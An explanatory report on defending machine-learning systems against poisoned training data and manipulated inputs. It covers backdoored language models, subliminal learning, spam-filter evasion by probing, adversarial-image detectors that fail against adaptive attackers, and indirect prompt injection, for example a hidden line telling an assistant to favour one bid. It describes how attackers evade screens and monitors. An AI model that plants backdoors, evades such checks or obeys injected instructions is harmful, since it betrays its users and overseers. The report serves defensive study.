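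It is also uncertain whether 250 comments would be enough, because nobody has shown that the count that worked for whole documents also works for comments. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 9,400 words for 250 of them, while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens. A comment is also a small part of a page about something else, whereas much of the text in those documents was devoted to the backdoor.

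Removing duplicate documents had no effect on the planted comments, probably because the filter compares whole pages, and two different articles with the same comment are still different pages. Deduplication should work better against an attacker who posts the same article on many sites, unless the attacker rewords each copy.

The other filters removed most of the pages, whether or not they contained planted comments. They passed 7.2% of pages with natural comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. A quality classifier is trained to recognise well-written text, so it can accept false text that is fluent. Filters that detect chat-transcript formatting would also miss much of the poison. Planted text without chat markers biased the largest model by 18.2 points before fine-tuning, nearly as much as the 19.0 points from text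 with them.

Some developers have another model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from poison that relied on gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims kept their meaning. Rewriting might therefore have disabled the gibberish backdoor in the 250-document study, though nobody has reported testing that. Advertisements were a poor route for poison because the crawler saves a page before the ads load.

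### Data that pass inspection one item at a time

Statistical filters often check whether a feature has become more or less common. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack that changes only how often two features occur together, leaving the frequency of each feature unchanged.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 portraits, half with hats and half with smiles, and the two features are unrelated, so there are 2,500 portraits of each combination. An attacker adds smiles to 500 of the unsmiling people with hats and removes them from 500 of the smiling people without hats. The collection still has 5,000 hats and 5,000 smiles, but 60% of people with hats now smile, compared with 40% of people without. An image generator trained on the collection may learn that hats and smiles go together.

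A defender who has reliable figures for the clean data can catch this attack by counting pairs of features. A computer can handle the 499,500 pairs that 1,000 features produce, but an attacker could switch to groups of three, of which there are about 166 million. The defender would also need to know which features to count. Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on image generators whose training data the attacker knew and could edit. They suggest that text systems have the same weakness but did not test any.

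Cloud and colleagues reported a more puzzling limit on content filters in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They deleted every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often, even though its training data contained no mention of cats for a filter to remove.

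The effect appears to be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it leaves the original model fixed and trains a small addition to it, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. At the best rank, training raised the share of one model's answers that named wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when the prompt was the same as in training, but only to 12.9% without the prompt.

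The title of Nief and colleagues' paper claims somewhat more than their experiments can prove. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, which they fine-tuned through the company's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether LoRA was responsible there too.

Subliminal learning is an unlikely threat to pretraining on web text, because developers train the model from scratch, and Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. The risk is greater for developers who fine-tune a model on text generated by a closely related model. Reading the text does not protect them, but a record of which model produced it would at least let them recognize the risk.

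### After training

If a finished model produces bad output, attribution methods can in principle trace it to its source in the training data. However, the poisoned-text experiment with RepT covered only 5,000 examples, far fewer than a web archive contains. A developer who knows the trigger phrase can start with a plain text search of the training data. This works well if the trigger is a rare string, but a search for ordinary words would also return many harmless pages. After finding the poisoned text, the developer must still retrain the model or try to train the behaviour away.

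Someone has to notice the fault first, and standard tests are unlikely to reveal it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On test prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. General corruption of the kind Halder and colleagues studied raises perplexity, but they measured the increase against a matching clean model, which a developer who suspects poisoning doesn't normally have.

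A tester is very unlikely to find a rare-string trigger by chance. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary-text trigger was more dangerous because a user could set it off by accident, but a tester might also discover it that way. A developer who runs the model many times on its intended users' real tasks and examines every command it issues has a reasonable chance of seeing such a backdoor before an attacker can profit from it.

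## Checking inputs when the model is in use

Screens for training data can't catch evasion inputs, such as a spam message reworded until it passes the filter. The defender has to check inputs as they arrive, and usually decide about each one straight away.

### Working out what the spammer would do

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) presents a spam filter that calculates how a spammer would disguise each message to get it past an ordinary filter with the least effort. It then classifies incoming mail on the assumption that spammers have done this.

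Both the filter and the spammer can gain or lose from their decisions. In one set of experiments, the filter gained 1 point for each correct decision, lost 1 for each spam message it delivered, and lost 10 for each legitimate message it blocked. The spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost 1 for each word he added. Compared with delivering a message, blocking it therefore leaves the filter 2 points better off if the message is spam and 11 points worse off if it is legitimate. Blocking is the better choice only when the odds that the message is spam are above 11 to 2, or 5.5 to 1.

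In an invented example, a certain sales pitch appears 100 times as spam and once as legitimate mail in every million messages. The odds of spam are 100 to 1, so an ordinary naive Bayes filter blocks it. This filter treats each word as separate evidence and counts a word's absence as well as its presence. The spammer then looks for words that occur in half of legitimate mail but only a third of spam. The absence of such a word multiplies the odds of spam by (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3, and its presence multiplies them by (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3, so adding the word halves the odds. Adding five such words reduces the odds from 100 to 1 to about 3 to 1, and the message gets through. The spammer in this example is willing to add up to 20 words, so he would give up only if the disguise took more than that.

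The adversary-aware filter replaces the probability of seeing a message x′ as spam with

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam),

where the sum runs over every message x that the spammer would send as x′. In the example, about three spam messages per million would contain the pitch and the five words anyway. The spammer would also convert the 100 plain pitches, which makes at least 103 spam messages against one legitimate one, so the filter blocks the disguised message.

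Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages.

| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not reported |
| Adds words, at 1 per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, at 0.1 per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms, at 1 per word | 408 | 164 |

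The ordinary filter also blocked two legitimate messages in each test. The adversary-aware filter blocked one in the synonym test and none in the others, because it treats a message that looks like undisguised spam as probably legitimate, on the assumption that a spammer would have disguised it. Under the same equations, spam sent without any disguise would get through, but the experiments don't cover that case.

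When the researchers let the contest run for many rounds with added words, it never settled. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam, so he dropped them. They then stopped being signs of spam, so he added them again.

The main weakness is the assumption that each side knows the other's costs and pay-offs, and that the spammer also knows what the filter has learned about each word. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged that this is unlikely in practice, though they thought each side could make a rough guess. They also assumed that nobody had tampered with the training data.

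### Counting the attacker's test messages

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption that an attacker knows a filter perfectly unrealistic, and asked how an attacker could learn about the filter by testing it. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers. He can send as many test messages as he likes to an account behind the filter and see which arrive. A type of filter counts as easy to attack if he can always find a nearly optimal disguise using a number of tests that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

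They studied linear classifiers, which compare a weighted total of the features with a threshold. If the attacker can vary the features continuously, he needs to change only the one that moves the total most relative to the cost of changing it. He can find how far to change it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

Words are harder, because a message either contains a word or doesn't. Even determining whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for every case. The attacker can avoid the problem as follows:

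1. Start from the message that gets through and list every word in which it differs from the sales pitch.
2. Undo one difference at a time, keeping the change if the message still gets through.
3. Try replacing two of the remaining differences with a single new one, and again keep whatever gets through.
4. Stop when neither step helps.

Lowd and Meek proved that the result differs from the pitch in at most twice as many ways as the best possible disguise does. If a disguise with fewer than half as many differences existed, at least one of its changes would do more than the two least useful changes in the attacker's message combined, so step 3 would still have found a replacement.

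They simulated the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. When the attacker could add or remove 1,000 common English words, he needed a median of 25,000 test messages against a naive Bayes filter and changed 34 words. Against a maximum entropy filter, another common linear type, he needed 10,000 test messages and changed 12 words. A list of 23,000 words let him change fewer words per message but raised the medians to 261,000 and 119,000 test messages, respectively. At least half of the altered messages had no more than 17% more changes than the minimum needed, and the worst had 50% more. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, the attacker couldn't begin because he never found a word that changed the filter's classification.

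The filter stayed the same throughout. An organisation that retrains every week would change the filter while the attacker was still testing it, and thousands of similar messages from one sender should be noticeable. In 2006 the Berkeley group suggested looking for clusters near the decision boundary to detect this kind of probing. But an attacker can also do much of his testing unseen, on a substitute model he has trained himself. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to detectors whose accepted or rejected region is convex, such as the sphere in the 2006 paper. The attacker can find a nearly optimal disguise against these detectors too, without mapping the whole boundary.

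### Three kinds of detector for altered images

The 2014 discovery that imperceptible changes to images could fool deep networks moved most of the research from email to images. Classifiers that label altered images correctly proved hard to build, so many researchers tried to detect such images and reject them.

One kind of detector simplifies an image and checks whether the model's output changes. Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi published in 2018, reduces the number of colours or blurs the image slightly. An unaltered photograph of a cat might score 0.92 for "cat" before simplification and 0.90 after. An altered photograph might score 0.85 for "dog" before and 0.10 after, because simplification has removed the carefully chosen pixel changes. The detector flags images whose scores change by more than a set amount.

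Another kind measures how far the image's representation lies from those of the training images. Lee and colleagues' 2018 detector calculates

(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

for each class c, where h is the image's representation, μ_c is the class average and Σ describes how much honest representations vary in each direction. It uses the smallest result. Dividing by the variation matters: a gap of 3 units counts as 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, but as 36 where it is 0.5.

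A defender can also generate altered images and train a second classifier to tell them from unaltered ones, or give the original model an extra class for "altered". The defender doesn't need to know in advance how altered images differ, but the classifier may learn only features specific to the attacks in its training set.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten detectors that used these and similar ideas. Many missed altered images even when the attacker didn't know which detector was in use. All ten failed when the attacker did know, because he could search for a small change that both fooled the model and got past the detector.

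Some supposed signs of tampering were artifacts of the test data. One detector looked for unusual activity in the directions in which unaltered images vary least. This worked on handwritten digits because the unaltered images have a blank border, which the attacks disturbed. The sign disappeared in photographs, which have no such border. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers had wrongly taken such properties to be intrinsic to altered images.

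### Why a strong detector would be surprising

Refusing to answer sounds much easier than answering correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Suppose an attacker can move an image x by at most a distance ε. A detector is robust on x if it classifies x itself correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or still gives the right label. From any such detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never refuses and is robust to changes of up to ε/2:

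1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

If the attacker has changed an image by no more than ε/2, the search always succeeds, because the original is within the search distance of ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so any label it gives the image is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect two errors in a message can correct one.

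The search is too slow for the construction to be used as a working classifier. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can move up or down by as many as four levels, there are up to 9 to the power of 3,072 images to search. The construction would contradict the detector's claims only if slow classifiers were as hard to build as fast ones, and Tramèr says it is unknown whether they are. He points to evidence that better robustness requires more training data, regardless of computing power. His construction needs no data beyond what the detector used, so he argues that a very strong detector should surprise us as much as a very strong classifier.

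He applied this check to 14 published detectors, converting their results where necessary by subtracting the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the ordinary error rate from 100%. Twelve of them implied a classifier much more accurate than the best one known. Feature squeezing implied 67% accuracy on altered ImageNet photographs, where the best classifier in the comparison reached 54%. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues' results implied 81%, compared with 59% for the best classifier, and another detector implied 75%, compared with 30%.

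The usual explanation for a detector's failure is that its inventors tested it against a few fixed attacks and assumed it would stop all others. One detector was tested against an attacker who adapted to it, but its results were still implausible. Its inventors claimed that it protected handwritten digits against changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can turn a 3 into an image that no detector could distinguish from a real 8, because it is one.

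The theorem also works in reverse, so a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. Results with mathematical guarantees closely match this. One classifier guaranteed correct answers on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 4/255, and a separately developed detector achieved 37% at 8/255. Detection therefore seems somewhat easier, by about a factor of two in the size of the change. But the theorem applies only to proper measures of distance, and the usual measure for stickers, the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, isn't one, so the theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to detect a sticker on a road sign.

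### GARD, 2019 to 2024

DARPA announced its programme on deception in February 2019, the same month that IARPA announced TrojAI, its programme on backdoors in finished models. To explain the need for its programme, DARPA (2019) cited an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's model had read as a 45 mph speed limit. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA asked for a theory of what makes models vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and a realistic way to test them.

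GARD was to start in December 2019 and run for 48 months in three phases. The first phase covered single sensors, the second several sensors of the same type, and the third combinations such as sound and video. Every team developing practical defences had to work on still images and either audio or video, and could address poisoning, evasion or both. At least one test in each phase had to involve physical objects. An organisation that built defences couldn't also build the testbed, so that no organisation would test its own work.

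DARPA included detection among the defences it wanted, because an early warning lets a system stop accepting input. However, it excluded projects that offered only detection, which it said "does not fully address the problem". For example, a car that correctly rejects a tampered stop sign must still either stop or drive on.

The programme had two main scores. Let N be the model's accuracy without an attack, P its accuracy under attack with no defence, B its accuracy under attack with a standard existing defence, and M its accuracy under attack with the new defence. The scores were

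(M − P)/(N − P) and (M − P)/(B − P).

The first score is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers, and the second is the amount it recovers divided by the amount the standard defence recovers. Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 95% to 15%, the standard defence raises it to 43%, and the new one raises it to 71%. The new defence recovers 56 of the 80 lost percentage points and the standard one recovers 28, so the scores are 56/80 = 0.7 and 56/28 = 2. These were the thresholds for images in the second phase. By the third phase, teams had to recover more than 95% of the lost accuracy and more than three times as much as the standard defence.

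For audio and video, the final target was more than a hundredfold improvement over the standard defence. A defence can't normally recover more accuracy than the attack has taken away, so the target could be met only if the standard defence recovered less than 1% of the loss.

Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams, with Intel as the prime contractor. Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google built the evaluation tools, which DARPA (2021) released to the public that December:

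- Armory is a testbed for running a defence against known attacks in repeatable scenarios and changing the conditions.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates GARD, supplies many of the attacks and defences that Armory uses. GARD paid for its further development.
- APRICOT is a set of images for testing whether printed patches fool models that locate objects.
- Google's self-study collection contains defences that are known to be broken, so that researchers can practise finding the faults.

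Bruce Draper, then the programme's manager, compared this openness to cryptography, where public attempts to break systems have made them better. DARPA noted that developers of earlier defences had often expected them to work against a range of attacks, then found that a minor variation defeated them.

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office responsible, said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against both digital noise and physical attacks. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the agency had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which could adapt them for military use. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. Turek's reported remarks include no scores to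 compare with the 2019 targets, so they are weak evidence that the defences met those targets. The test tools are easier to assess because anyone can run them. The Python package *Armory-library* offers GARD's testing methods to general users.

GARD was basic research and excluded attacks on military systems. A later programme, SABER, is meant to find out how vulnerable such systems are in operation. DARPA's announcement of SABER, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), acknowledged that researchers had demonstrated attacks on AI mostly in laboratories, under conditions they controlled.

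### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it works on as one stretch of text, so it may follow an instruction contained in a document. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. For example, if the organisation uses an assistant to summarise bids for a contract, a bidder might add a line in white type telling the assistant to describe his bid as the strongest. An assistant that can send email or run programs could do much more harm.

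The designer of an image detector can assume that the attacker makes only small changes. This assumption doesn't hold for hidden instructions, because the attacker writes the whole document and can phrase the instruction in any way. Flagging every instruction would also catch ordinary requests in emails, such as "Please reply by Friday", so the detector has to identify text meant to redirect the assistant away from what its user asked for.

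The simplest detectors are small classifiers trained on examples of injected and ordinary text, such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2, released in 2025. Meta tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for an AI assistant, with attacks planted in the emails and web pages the assistant reads. Prompt Guard 2 cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 7.5% and hardly affected the assistant's ordinary work. Meta then added a second model that reads the assistant's reasoning and checks whether its actions still serve the user's request. Together, the two models cut the share of successful attacks to 1.75%, but the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed fell from about 48% to 43%.

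A general-purpose language model can do the same job without special training. In PromptArmor, which Shi, Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, a separate model reads each document before the assistant does and deletes any injected instructions it finds. On AgentDojo, PromptArmor missed fewer than 1% of the injections and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean inputs. The extra call to a large model for each document takes time and money.

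Known-answer detection checks a document for injected instructions by testing how a separate model responds to it. The defender tells this model to repeat a secret code and ignore the text that follows, then gives it the document. If the model doesn't return the code, something in the document has probably overridden the instruction. DataSentinel, a 2025 version by Liu, Jia and colleagues, trains the separate model to be especially vulnerable to injected instructions, so that even a weak injection stops it from repeating the code. They train the model against an attacker who is trying to evade detection, an approach that descends from the 2004 spam game.

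Other detectors use the model's internal representation. TaskTracker, by Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, records it after the model has read the user's request and again after it has read the document. An honest document should change the representation without changing the task. A linear classifier trained on the difference between the two recordings had an AUC above 0.99, even on kinds of attack not in its training data. The defender needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models as online services generally don't provide.

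Most of these figures come from fixed collections of attacks. When researchers tested detectors in 2025 against attackers who could adapt their text to each one, the attackers got past most of them. An organisation can limit the damage from a missed injection by restricting what the assistant can do. If an employee has to approve every outgoing payment, the employee can still reject an invoice that a hidden instruction told the assistant to pay.

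## Judging whether a detector works

A detector can do well in a published test because it is good, or because the attacks were weak, familiar or few. To tell which, a tester can work in this order:

1. Write down what the attacker knows, how much data he can plant and what he can change in each example.
2. Set some types of attack aside, and don't use them to build or tune the detector.
3. Fix the threshold before the test.
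4. Run the detector on the attacks set aside. Then let a tester who knows exactly how the detector works try to get past it.
5. Train the final model on the data that the detector lets through, and measure how accurate the model is and how often the attack succeeds.

Holding out attack types guards against detectors that fit one benchmark too closely. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested three methods that had caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models in a TrojAI round. They used backdoored models of their own, varying only how intensively each model trained on the poisoned data. An attacker can train for 200 passes at a high learning rate, or cut the poisoned share from 3% to 0.5% and train less intensively. Both changes made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one setting, a classifier that inspects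 model weights went from catching every backdoored model to catching none. Either change takes the attacker little extra effort, because he trains the model only once.

*TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for training sets that combine images and text, was tested against more varied attacks. They entered at different stages, from pretraining to instruction tuning, and aimed to produce different kinds of bad output. The experimenters also confirmed that each attack worked on an undefended model. Without this check, a defence can get credit for stopping an attack that would have failed anyway.

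A failed attack doesn't show that every attack would fail, so robustness measured this way is only an upper bound, as Biggio pointed out in his 2025 lecture. Many defences failed easily once somebody adjusted or repaired the attack, and he found that widely used software libraries had contained faulty versions of one standard attack. The tester has to adapt the attack to the detector, as Carlini and Wagner did when they beat ten detectors in 2017. It helps to try the attack code first on a defence that others have already broken. The tester must also check that the adapted data still harm the model, since poison weak enough to evade the detector may be too weak to harm it.

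A backdoor hardly changes a model's accuracy, so the final model needs its own attack test. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, a small study of handwritten digits and clothing images, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) found that accuracy hardly changed in simple classifiers as well as neural networks.

Another comparison, against random deletion, takes almost no effort. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) includes a control "defence" that deletes 10% of the examples at random. A detector that removes the same share should do clearly better, but some methods don't. Han and colleagues report that the Meta-Sift researchers tested five ways of selecting clean images, and that several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

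### What a perfect score on 120 messages allows

In Nelson and colleagues' 2008 test, RONI flagged all 105 attack messages and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms among 120 honest messages is

(1 − p)¹²⁰.

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 2.5%, so at the usual 95% confidence, a tester can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to 2.5%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of honest examples. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 honest messages with no false alarms.

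Suppose the organisation screens 10,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches all 100 attacks but has a false-positive rate of 2.5% would also flag about 250 honest messages, so fewer than three in ten flagged messages would be attacks.

The researchers also chose their cut-off only after scoring the messages, using those same scores. The highest score for ordinary spam was 4.4 and the lowest for an attack was 6.8. If later messages come from the same source as the 120 ordinary ones, each has a 1 in 121 chance of scoring above 4.4. Among 9,900 honest messages, about 80 would do so, and we can't tell from the test how many of those would also score above 6.8.

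All 120 non-attack messages were spam, so the test gives no false-positive rate for legitimate mail, the mail whose loss from the training set would harm the organisation most. The 105 attack messages came from only seven dictionary attacks, each repeated 15 times. If each new variant counts as one trial, a detector that catches seven out of seven could still miss up to 35% of variants. The true miss rate could be even higher, because the calculation assumes the seven are a random sample of everything an attacker might send.

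Nobody tested RONI against attackers who knew how it worked. Nelson and colleagues recognised that attackers could adjust the length and vocabulary of their messages to escape detection, but wrote that "we avoid pursuing this arms race here". They called the experiments preliminary and planned larger ones. In 2010 the Berkeley group tested RONI with a cut-off chosen using a separate set of messages, and it rejected about 3% of honest mail. That is close to the rate the arithmetic had shown was possible, although the settings were different.

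### False alarms in a web-sized collection

Poisoned text on the web may be much rarer than one document in a hundred. Suppose a collection of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for the attack in the 2025 pretraining study, and a detector catches 99% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags about 248 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, is about 0.25%, or one in 400.

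The same detector would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set that was half poison. Catching the last 1% of the poison in the web collection would hardly help, because it would add only two or three documents. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 2.5 per million for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned. To demonstrate that rate, the detector would have to check about 1.2 million honest documents without a false alarm.

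Whether a precision of 0.25% is a problem depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Reading each one for a minute would take nearly 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. Deleting them all would remove only 0.1% of the collection and leave two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the 2025 experiments. A detector that raises too many false alarms for manual review can therefore still be a good filter, provided the legitimate documents it deletes are no great loss.

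### Combining screens

A developer can run a second screen on whatever the first one flags. The benefit depends on whether the two screens make the same mistakes. The table continues the example, with a second screen that also catches 99% of poison and has an overall false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Screening | Poisoned documents flagged | Honest documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 248 | 100,000 | 0.25% |
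| Two screens with unrelated errors | 245 | 100 | 71% |
| Two screens, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 245 | 50,000 | 0.5% |

Two screens are likely to share false alarms when they measure nearly the same thing. For example, two screens that look for outliers in the same representation will both tend to flag an honest message in Portuguese. *TraceGuard* ranks the training data in several ways and counts how many rankings place an example in the top 10%. With three rankings, the share of honest examples in the top 10% of all three would be 0.1% if the rankings were unrelated and 10% if they were identical.

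A developer who worries more about missed poison can instead remove anything that either screen flags. If each screen misses 10% of poison and the misses are unrelated, only 1% gets past both. But against an adaptive attacker, the misses will be related. Koh and colleagues designed poison to pass five screens at once, and adding a fifth screen to the other four would have helped very little against it.

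Checks at different stages are less likely to fail together. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes two defences for models that summarise text. One filters training examples by their influence on the model, and the other measures how fragile the finished model is to altered input. The researchers poisoned 10% of the data and spread the poison evenly across the range of influence scores, which reduced the share the filter caught from 90.4% to 73.8%. The fragility test still identified all the poisoned models, but their average score of 8.1 was only narrowly above the threshold of 7.5. An attacker who designed poison to evade both checks might remove that margin.

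### What it costs to discard honest data

Han and colleagues require three things of a defence: the attack should fail, the model should be nearly as accurate as one trained on clean data, and few examples should be discarded. A defence can stop the attack by deleting most of the training set, while one that deletes nothing may still meet the other two requirements. In their backdoor tests, only one rival defence suppressed the attacks significantly better than SAGE, and it discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell below 50%.

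A detector's false alarms can also make a model much less accurate for a small group of people while barely changing its overall accuracy. Suppose 300 of the organisation's 9,900 honest messages are in Portuguese, and the detector wrongly flags 250 honest messages, or 2.5%. If all 250 are in Portuguese, the organisation loses five-sixths of its Portuguese training mail. The spam filter's accuracy on Portuguese mail might then drop from 95% to 70%. Since only 3% of the mail is in Portuguese, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.75 percentage points, which an operator could easily mistake for random variation.

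People who write in a dialect or a second language run the same risk, as do new customers and patients with rare diseases. People whose mail the filter then blocks may never find out why nobody answers. An attacker could try to cause this by planting messages that resemble a rival's, so that the detector removes the rival's mail along with the poison.

The remedy is to measure the false-positive rate separately for each group that matters, which requires enough honest examples from each. Showing that the rate for Portuguese mail is below 2.5% takes about 120 Portuguese messages without a false alarm, and a smaller group may not have that many. An organisation can also hold flagged data for review instead of deleting it. Reviewing every flagged item is realistic for 350 emails. For 100,000 web documents, a developer can read a sample from each language or type of site to see what the detector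 is removing.

### Benchmarks that changed the rankings

Comparative benchmarks run many attacks and defences under the same conditions. According to Khan and Abusaqer, an early benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack varies substantially with the training procedure, the network and the dataset. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that backdoor defences are just as sensitive.

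They first reviewed 183 papers on such defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run, and most didn't discuss how it affects an unpoisoned model. Defences that act before training, as many of the data screens do, made up less than 5% of the total.

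Abad and colleagues then ran about 3,000 experiments on around 15 defences. The table gives results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, averaged over several attacks and network designs. NAD and AIBD work on a model that has already been trained, while PDB changes the training process.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, α = 1% | Success of the trigger, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
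| PDB | 71.6% | 64.8% | 36.7% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 64.5% | 33.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 57.9% | 63.5% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 12.3% | 22.7% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 2.9% | 0.1% |

AIBD would rank first on the trigger's success alone, but it leaves a model that is wrong 97% of the time. PDB and NAD offer the best compromise here between keeping accuracy and blocking the trigger. The order was different on ImageNet-1K, where Meta-Sift kept accuracy at about 71% and held the trigger's success below 1%, while PDB failed to produce a result and NAD severely damaged the model.

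Spectral signatures also did much worse than in the original 2018 experiments, where retraining had brought the trigger's success rate to within about one percentage point of a clean network's. In the new tests, the trigger worked an average of 63.5% of the time at α = 1% and 95.3% at α = 20%. The two results are compatible because the new averages include attacks and network designs that the original experiments did not.

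Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably underestimates several of them. Setting Meta-Sift to select a different number of clean images might have prevented its failure on CIFAR-100, but a defender facing an unknown attack has no obvious way to find the right setting. The comparison covers only images and fewer than a tenth of the defences reviewed.

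Chance also affects these rankings. When the researchers repeated one test ten times, the trigger's success varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a lead in a single run may be due to chance. They tested detectors of backdoored models on ten poisoned models at a time, and a detector that catches all ten could still have a true miss rate of 26%.

Averaging an attack's success over many targets can also hide how much the risk varies between them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, point out that researchers usually report average success over randomly chosen targets, although some targets are far easier to attack than others. An attack with a 20% success rate might almost always work on one fifth of messages and never on the rest. Xu and colleagues use only a clean model to estimate which examples are most vulnerable,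 so a defender could give those examples extra protection before any attack.

### What firms know about the problem

Published surveys give little idea of how many firms screen their training data. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises surveys that dealt mainly with awareness and skills. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems. Boenisch and colleagues interviewed 72 practitioners and found that they had little awareness of security and privacy threats because they prioritised making the product work. Bieringer and colleagues studied small companies and found that practitioners often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems.

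Kakkad and colleagues' own survey had only 12 participants. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning itself was not significantly linked to concern. With so few people and six separate comparisons, some of these results could be due to chance. The researchers recruited some participants at a cybersecurity conference in 2023, so the answers may not represent most firms, or firms today.

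A firm whose engineers lack these skills is unlikely to attack its own detector well. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated red team, a group that attacks the organisation's own systems to find weaknesses, or use a certification body to test models before critical use. Either would also separate the people who build a detector from those who judge it, as DARPA required in GARD.

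### How much to assume the attacker knows

Researchers disagree about whether a detector has to withstand an attacker who knows everything about it. Those who think it does argue that secrets leak and that many detectors are public anyway, so an attacker can download one and practice evading it. A detector may also stay in use for years, which gives attackers time to learn how it works. But Nelson warned that assuming an attacker has unlimited power can be needlessly pessimistic, and real attackers are often crude, like those who cropped and blurred their phishing pages. A simple detector that stops such attackers is worth having even if an expert could evade it.

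How well secrecy protects a detector depends largely on how quickly an attacker learns whether he has succeeded. A spammer can send a message to his own account and see at once whether it arrives. Somebody who plants pages for a web crawl may wait months for the finished model, and even then can't see which pages the screen removed. Secrecy should therefore protect a screen for training data better than it protects a spam filter.

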